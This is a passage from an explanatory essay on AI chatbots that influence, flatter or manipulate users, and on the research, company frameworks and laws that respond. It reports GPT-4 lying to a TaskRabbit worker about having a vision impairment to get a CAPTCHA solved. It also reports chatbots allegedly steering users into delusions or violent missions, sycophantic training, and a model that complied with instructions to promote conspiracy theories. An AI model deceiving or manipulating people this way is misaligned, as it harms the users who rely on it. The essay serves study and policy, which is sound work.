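The largest campaign on behalf of a particular model was for GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested under the slogan #keep4o, some describing the loss as a bereavement, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026, despite petitions and further protests, on the grounds that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But users without a subscription could no longer choose it, so the figure understates how many people wanted to keep it.

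The 2025 protest resembled Lopez's pattern in that people were campaigning for the survival of a model that had flattered them, but Huiqian Lai's study of 1,482 social media posts from the protest suggests that their reasons were more mixed. Some users had built GPT-4o into their work, while others were attached to it as a companion. Lai also found that the way OpenAI took away users' choice, without asking them, helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights.

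People often campaign for things they like. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, angry customers got the old one back within three months, and manipulation isn't needed to explain their campaign. Some users likewise have ordinary reasons to want GPT-4o, such as a writer who finds that it gives better feedback on dialogue, or a disabled person who has spent months adapting it to their needs.

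People can also freely prefer something because they are attached to it. Most people would campaign to save a choir they had sung in for years, and their affection for it would be part of their reason. GPT-4o is different because its developer had trained it on people's approval, and so had partly shaped it to produce the preference that users then expressed. The experiments on attachment also give some reason for caution, since people do not always choose the chatbot that is best for them or enjoy the one they want.

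Evidence about individuals could help separate a freely held preference from dependence. A preference looks freely held if the person knows how the model was trained, still prefers its answers when they don't know which model wrote them, and feels the same after a month without it. It looks more like dependence if they no longer enjoy the conversations but can't stop. Many users would probably fall in between. Someone might prefer GPT-4o's style in a blind test and also be unable to go an evening without it.

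The campaign's origin is uncertain for a similar reason. A petition against GPT-4o's withdrawal would look the same online whether a user had the idea and asked GPT-4o to draft it, or GPT-4o suggested it after the user expressed sadness about the withdrawal.

### People hired by software

Payment is a simpler way for software to get a person to act. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, researchers at the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, asked the model to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

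The researchers had asked the model to write out its reasoning, and it had written that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The model therefore came up with the lie itself, but much of the rest came from people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the researchers had suggested using TaskRabbit and that a person carried out the model's actions on the web. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a worker during a task, but not that it would have thought of hiring one.

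Since then, the practical obstacles have shrunk. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents (models that can take actions such as sending messages and making bookings) hire people for physical jobs. Workers list their skills and hourly rates, and agents can search the listings, give instructions and arrange payment. At first, many more people signed up than there were jobs for.

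Someone who collects a parcel for £20 does it for the money and can judge whether the money is worth it. Nothing bypasses their judgement, so this is not manipulation, whether the employer is a person or a program. It isn't a delusion either, and the worker will stop once they are no longer paid.

An employer manipulates a worker by hiding a purpose that would have changed the worker's decision. Employers don't have to explain everything, and couriers, for example, rarely know what is in a parcel. But a worker who agrees to photograph the back doors of an office would want to know that the client is planning a burglary. A worker who isn't told this hasn't consented to helping a burglar. The danger also exists without AI. In 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, and both said they thought they were taking part in a television prank.

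In a milder case, WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered to work through RentAHuman soon after it opened. One listing offered $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic in thanks for its chatbot Claude. The listing hid that the job was an advertisement for a start-up, whose name was on the accompanying note, and Rogers learned this only after being accepted. Because a company was behind the listing, it is misleading to say simply that an AI hired someone, as an agent that places an order is often carrying out its owner's plan.

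Software could make it easier to hide a task's purpose by dividing the work among several people. One worker could rent a van, another buy chemicals and a third deliver a box, each for an innocent-sounding reason. A human organiser can do this too, but has to find and deal with every worker, whereas an AI agent can message dozens at once. But hiring leaves payment records and job descriptions, which investigators can piece together more easily than the private conversations of a man who believes he is on a secret mission.

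### Who originated the act

Some lawsuits make more than one claim about cause. O'Brien reports that the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her in 2025, allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. He could have been delusional before he used ChatGPT and still have got his suspicion of his mother from it. It is therefore easier to determine who originated an act by asking separately who originated the belief, the goal, the target, the time and the means.

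The most obvious evidence of whether the person or the chatbot originated a plan is who mentioned each part first. In the Windsor case, Chail announced the goal and Sarai approved of it. In the Gavalas case, the complaint attributes the robot, the truck and the instruction to leave no witnesses to Gemini. If the full logs confirm this, the model originated most of the plan, even if Gavalas asked it for real places. But a log does not show what the person was already planning, so investigators also need diaries, purchases, internet searches and conversations with friends, which can reveal an earlier plan, as Chail's job application did.

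A suggestion can also be implicit. A user who asks "what would it take to free you?" makes a mission a natural reply without proposing one. Investigators could measure how much such hints mattered by replaying the conversation. They would give the same model the log up to the message before the mission and generate the next reply 100 times. If 60 of the replies sent the user to a real place, the mission would be a predictable result of the conversation. They would then remove the user's hints and repeat the test. If the missions disappeared, the hints were necessary. If they persisted, the model would have been likely to propose one to a much less suggestible person.

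A replay requires the original version of the model, with the same memory and settings. Companies withdraw old models, and outsiders cannot run Gemini or GPT-4o on their own computers, so a court might have to order a company to preserve that version. Gemini Live was also responding to how Gavalas's voice sounded, which a replay would leave out unless Google had kept recordings.

What happens after a setback also helps show whether the person or the chatbot is leading. The person is probably following if they drop the idea and return to it only when the chatbot brings it up again. Someone who rephrases a request after each refusal, or switches to another model to get a different answer, is probably leading. The available accounts of the Gavalas case contain signs of both, since Gemini allegedly devised a second mission after the first failed, and Gavalas steered it back to the story when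 it broke character.

None of this would establish what the person would have done without the chatbot, because nobody can rerun events without it. Whether a chatbot originated an act is a separate question from whether it was necessary for the act. A man determined to serve an AI might have accepted his mission from any chatbot that gave him one. Chail had the idea before Sarai was involved, but he might have stayed at home if Sarai had told him to talk to his family.

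Knowing whether a plan came from the user or the chatbot also doesn't settle who is to blame. According to O'Brien, OpenAI identified a Canadian user's account in 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered telling the police. The user killed eight people the following February. Even if the user came up with the plan alone, the company had information that might have helped prevent the killings.

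## Protections and rules

Researchers have tested labels, warnings and short lessons that prepare people for a persuasive chatbot. A good protection would weaken misleading influence without making accurate advice less effective. Most of the experiments tested only one of these effects, so a protection that looks successful may just make people harder to persuade in general.

### Labels during the conversation

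In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics to the user during the conversation. In their experiment, 488 people in the US asked a Gemini model for everyday advice. The model had a hidden harmful aim, such as steering people who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

About half the participants had the interface. After the model's third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. Each reply that used a tactic carried a tag naming the kind of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Users could click to see the phrase, how it might be influencing them and what hidden aim it might serve. People moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief without the interface, and 3.3 points with it.

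The labels were unusually accurate because the model had to choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. A real swindler's chatbot would not disclose its tactics. The team also tried having a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, but it agreed with human annotators hardly more often than chance. The two annotators agreed only moderately with each other. Nobody has a near-perfect detector, so the experiment shows what labels could achieve if one existed.

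Every participant also talked to a harmful chatbot, so it is unknown how the labels affect people's response to good advice. If a faulty detector tagged an honest warning about debt as "emotional pressure", users might well ignore the warning. Slight evidence suggests that the labels made people think about the advice instead of dismissing it. Users argued with the substance of the advice in 28% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in under 5%. But they went along with the advice in 40%, and the researchers did not analyse the other group's messages for comparison.

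### Warnings before the conversation

A warning is much simpler to provide, because it doesn't require detecting anything. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested one in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before a political conversation with a language model, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that someone can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%, and their general trust in AI did not fall significantly. Also telling people which side the model would argue for had no detectable additional effect.

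The headline figure, an average of percentage reductions across topics, may overstate the warning's effect. When the researchers averaged the reductions in points instead, the warning removed about 2 points, compared with a shift of about 8 in the control group, which is closer to a quarter. The two methods weight the topics differently, but both show a real effect.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI is not enough to protect them from persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved people 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive goal, and moved only 6.3 points. The label alone probably failed because people already knew they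 were talking to an AI. At least 98% of people in every group knew this, and 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

Warnings about motive are also less effective against flattery and sales talk. One of the labels that failed in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* told users that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong". They trusted it slightly less but felt just as understood and cared for, which may explain why the label failed. When Salvi and colleagues marked sponsored books and warned shoppers that the chatbot would promote some of them, the share who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, not a significant change. Shoppers who know that a book is sponsored may still want it because the chatbot has given them reasons to.

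### Whether warnings also weaken the truth

Orchinik and Rand chose political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so their result does not show whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad. They say the effect on beneficial persuasion still needs testing.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* tested a chatbot that was instructed to stay truthful while correcting economic beliefs that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some of the 2,144 participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed, and saw a picture of Sam Altman with one of its politicians. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 28%, and the share of people who completely abandoned their misconception fell from 34% to 22%. The warned participants wrote more and argued more, so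 they were still paying attention but were putting their effort into resisting a correct argument.

A warning that doesn't mention political parties may weaken debunking less. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, told some believers in conspiracy theories that the AI would try to change their minds. Accurate debunking then lowered belief by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so it could easily have missed a loss of a quarter.

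| Protection | What the chatbot did | Effect without it | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on tactics | Pursued a hidden harmful aim | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| "AI-generated" label | Argued for a policy | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| The same label plus the chatbot's instructions | Argued for a policy | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| "Sponsored" labels and a warning | Promoted certain books | 61.2% chose one | 55.5% chose one |
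| Warning of bias towards the other party | Corrected economic misconceptions | 1.20 on a 0–4 scale | 0.86 on a 0–4 scale |
| Warning that the AI will try to persuade | Debunked conspiracy theories | 10.9 points | 9.1 points |

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing both kinds of influence together. Half of the 274 participants watched a video on the history of AI. The others took an interactive lesson in which they played a language model in training and learned how training can make its answers persuasive or biased. Each person then talked with a chatbot that asked for a donation to charity, tried to get money out of them for no good cause, or recommended a hotel.

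The lesson lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% (uncertainty range 4% to 65%). Fewer people were persuaded in every scenario, including the charity one. Among people who paid, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity on average ($72, compared with $63 for the others) and less to the swindler ($43, compared with $61). These averages leave out everyone who paid nothing and come from small groups, so they are only weak evidence that the lesson made people more discerning.

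A permanent warning on every chatbot could leave people worse informed if it weakens accurate persuasion along with misleading persuasion. Suppose nine of a person's ten conversations with chatbots move her 10 points towards the truth and one moves her 10 points away from it. A warning that halves every effect would prevent 5 points of error but also 45 points of correction. The case is stronger for a notice that appears only when somebody has instructed the model to persuade, but it works only if that person discloses the instruction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be compulsory and open to audit.

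In principle, changing the model avoids the problem. In the conspiracy experiments, instructing the model to be truthful weakened its promotion of conspiracy theories but not its debunking of them. No protection aimed at users has yet been shown to be this selective. To test whether a warning can be, researchers would need to give the same warning to people talking to an honest model and to people talking to a misleading one.

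### Google DeepMind's threshold

Some developers test how manipulative a model is before releasing it. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Under the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published in April, a model reaches the harmful manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", likely causing additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

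The procedure has several steps:

1. Before the first public release of a new frontier model, the company runs "early warning" tests. For manipulation, these include experiments with people like those that Akbulut and colleagues describe.
2. It compares the results with an alert threshold, set low enough to give notice before a model becomes dangerous.
3. If a model passes the alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the real one and prepares a response.
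4. If a model reaches the real threshold, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. An internal governance body has to accept the remaining risk before release.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than non-AI material, but not significantly more than earlier models, and that it stayed below the alert threshold. The comparison with earlier models offers little reassurance, because small increases from one model to the next can add up to a large one even if no single increase is significant. The comparison with non-AI material is therefore more important to track.

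The framework also lets the company consider what its competitors have released. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing a new model adds less risk. That is true of each release taken alone, but if every company reasons this way, the safeguards of the least careful company become the standard for all of them.

The threshold concerns large-scale misuse, such as a campaign of deception. It was not designed for a chatbot that flatters one lonely person into a delusion, as Gemini allegedly did with Jonathan Gavalas. In that case, no one was using the chatbot to deceive him, and one death is far below what such frameworks mean by "severe scale".

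xAI has a similar category. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from 2023, had listed it among the dangerous capabilities that the company would measure before release. OpenAI explained that the framework was for severe harms, which it defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. The company said it would address persuasion through measures such as rules for its models' behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

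OpenAI's approach has some merit, because persuasion usually does its damage slowly and other people have time to respond. Google DeepMind makes much the same observation, but uses it to justify lighter security for manipulative models, not to stop testing for them. However, OpenAI's investigations start only after release. They also look for customers who misuse a model, so they would miss a model that misleads people without being asked to.

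Even if OpenAI had kept the category, a test of how well a model argues would probably have missed the flattering version of GPT-4o released later in April 2025, because the update made the model more agreeable and not necessarily more persuasive. In October 2025, the company said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, which is closer to what went wrong.

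OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents describing how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. It allows appeals to emotion if they are accurate and relevant. It adds that if Claude would not want to disclose how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Under the constitution, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection.

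These are good standards, but publishing them doesn't show that a model follows them. Claude Opus 4.6 came out after the constitution, yet it almost always complied when researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories. The people it was talking to had not asked it to argue a case. This weakens the possible defence that the researchers were responsible for the aim and that a model may argue a case on request, as an actor or a debating coach does.

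### European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. A system is illegal under the main clause only if all of these are true:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
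- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second clause bans exploiting weaknesses that come from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Because of the words "or effect", a regulator does not have to prove that a company intended to distort anyone's behaviour. However, the threshold of significant harm makes the rule harder to enforce. Pleading with users to stay on a companion app is a manipulative technique, but an extra minute of chat is hardly significant harm. The minutes might add up to significant harm over a year, but proving that would take a long-term study, which nobody has done.

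The threshold also makes testing difficult, because no ethical experiment can inflict significant harm on its participants. Regulators will probably have to rely on complaints and court cases, after the harm has happened, to learn whether a model meets it.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has also required chatbot providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI. This protects people from mistaking an AI for a human, which may matter more on a phone call or social media than with a chatbot on a website. It probably won't reduce persuasion, since the label that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested failed to do so. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsor and explain any targeting based on personal data.

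Makers of general-purpose models have further duties, and can show that they meet them by following a voluntary European Code of Practice. Companies that follow the Code must always assess their most capable models for four risks. One is harmful manipulation, particularly of large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, a few months after it stopped tracking persuasion under its own risk framework.

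### Companion chatbots in California and China

California's SB 243, which came into force on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots but not customer service bots and similar tools. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it is human, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

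The crisis procedure could save lives. The reminders address a mistake that few adults make, although a child may be more easily confused. An early draft of the bill would also have restricted features that encourage people to keep using the chatbot, but legislators removed that provision. The final law therefore doesn't address the tactic that kept people chatting longest in the experiment on farewells, which was the chatbot's promise that it had one more thing to say.

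China's internet regulator published more ambitious draft rules for human-like chatbots in December 2025. The draft would ban providers from setting out to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or make them addicted. Providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and step in when a user showed signs of dependence. They would also have to end a companion's conversation promptly when the user asked to leave, which would make most of the manipulative farewells illegal.

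The drawback of the Chinese approach is that providers cannot tell who is becoming dependent without monitoring users' emotions, and people confide in companions partly because they expect privacy. A rule about goodbyes avoids this problem because it requires no judgement about anyone's state of mind. An inspector can check compliance by saying goodbye to a companion and seeing how it responds.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

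US states have also sued OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general did so on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases helped users with suicide or violence or failed to discourage it. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

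The claim about safety is partly about what OpenAI told its customers, so it may be easier to prove than a claim that ChatGPT caused a particular death. A court would not have to work out what one person would have done without the chatbot. The free-speech defence that Google has raised in the Gavalas case should also be weaker here, since American law gives little protection to misleading statements about a product. But a win would mainly force a company to describe its chatbot honestly, and the company could go on selling the same chatbot.

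California filed a separate suit against OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents. The suit has little to do with influence on users.

### True advice that ends in regret

Most of these rules target deception, pressure or danger to life, none of which is present in the following hypothetical case. A 40-year-old accountant tells a chatbot that she has wanted to open a café for years. The chatbot warmly and truthfully replies that she has enough savings for the lease, understands accounts better than most new owners, and has now raised the idea in five conversations. She resigns, the café fails within a year, and she wishes she had kept her job.

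Article 5 does not cover this case because nobody used a manipulative technique, though the harm may be significant. The case is also far too small to meet Google DeepMind's threshold. An interface that labels tactics would have little to label, and a warning about hidden motives would be false. The accountant had the capacity to decide, decided freely and knew the basic facts, so she consented by the usual test from medical ethics.

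Defenders of autonomy would say this is how it should be. Adults are entitled to take risks with their own lives, and regret is a poor guide to whether a decision was wrong, because a sensible gamble can still fail. Suppose that of every 100 people who get this encouragement and act on it, 60 are glad and 40 are sorry. A rule against giving it would protect the 40 but make the 60 worse off, and nobody can tell in advance who will be in which group. A chatbot that withheld encouraging facts from the accountant for her own good would be steering her by hiding information, which is much closer to manipulation than what it did.

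People may also stand by choices a chatbot has steered them into. After learning which books were sponsored, most of those who had kept their book stood by their choice. But only a dollar was at stake, and people might feel differently about choosing a career.

The argument for a duty of care starts with the differences between a chatbot and a friend. A friend who gives bad advice faces at least social consequences. The company behind a chatbot has the same conversation with thousands of people, can study how they turn out, and may have trained the model to say what users approve of. Even true encouragement from a chatbot may have been chosen because it was pleasant. Society already expects more than truth from people in a comparable position. For example, a financial adviser who says only true things about an investment can still be at fault for not asking whether the client can afford to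 lose the money.

Critics of such a duty can object that most people consult a chatbot because it isn't a professional, and that companies afraid of being sued would fill every answer with caveats. A chatbot would also need to know a lot about its users to judge what suits them. These are good objections to making companies liable whenever a user regrets something, but they are weaker against a narrower duty that would apply only to steps that are expensive or hard to reverse and would leave the decision with the user. Under this duty, the chatbot would have to mention the main risk and ask the accountant how long she could live without an income before encouraging her to resign.

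Telling her the main risk doesn't violate her autonomy, because it helps her choose for herself. If she hears it and resigns anyway, the company has met its responsibility, whether or not the café succeeds. But if the chatbot had a record of her debts from an earlier conversation and didn't mention them, its advice was true but careless, and the company should be held responsible. An auditor could check for this before anyone is harmed by giving a model 1,000 such plans and counting how often it raises the most important risk before encouraging the user.
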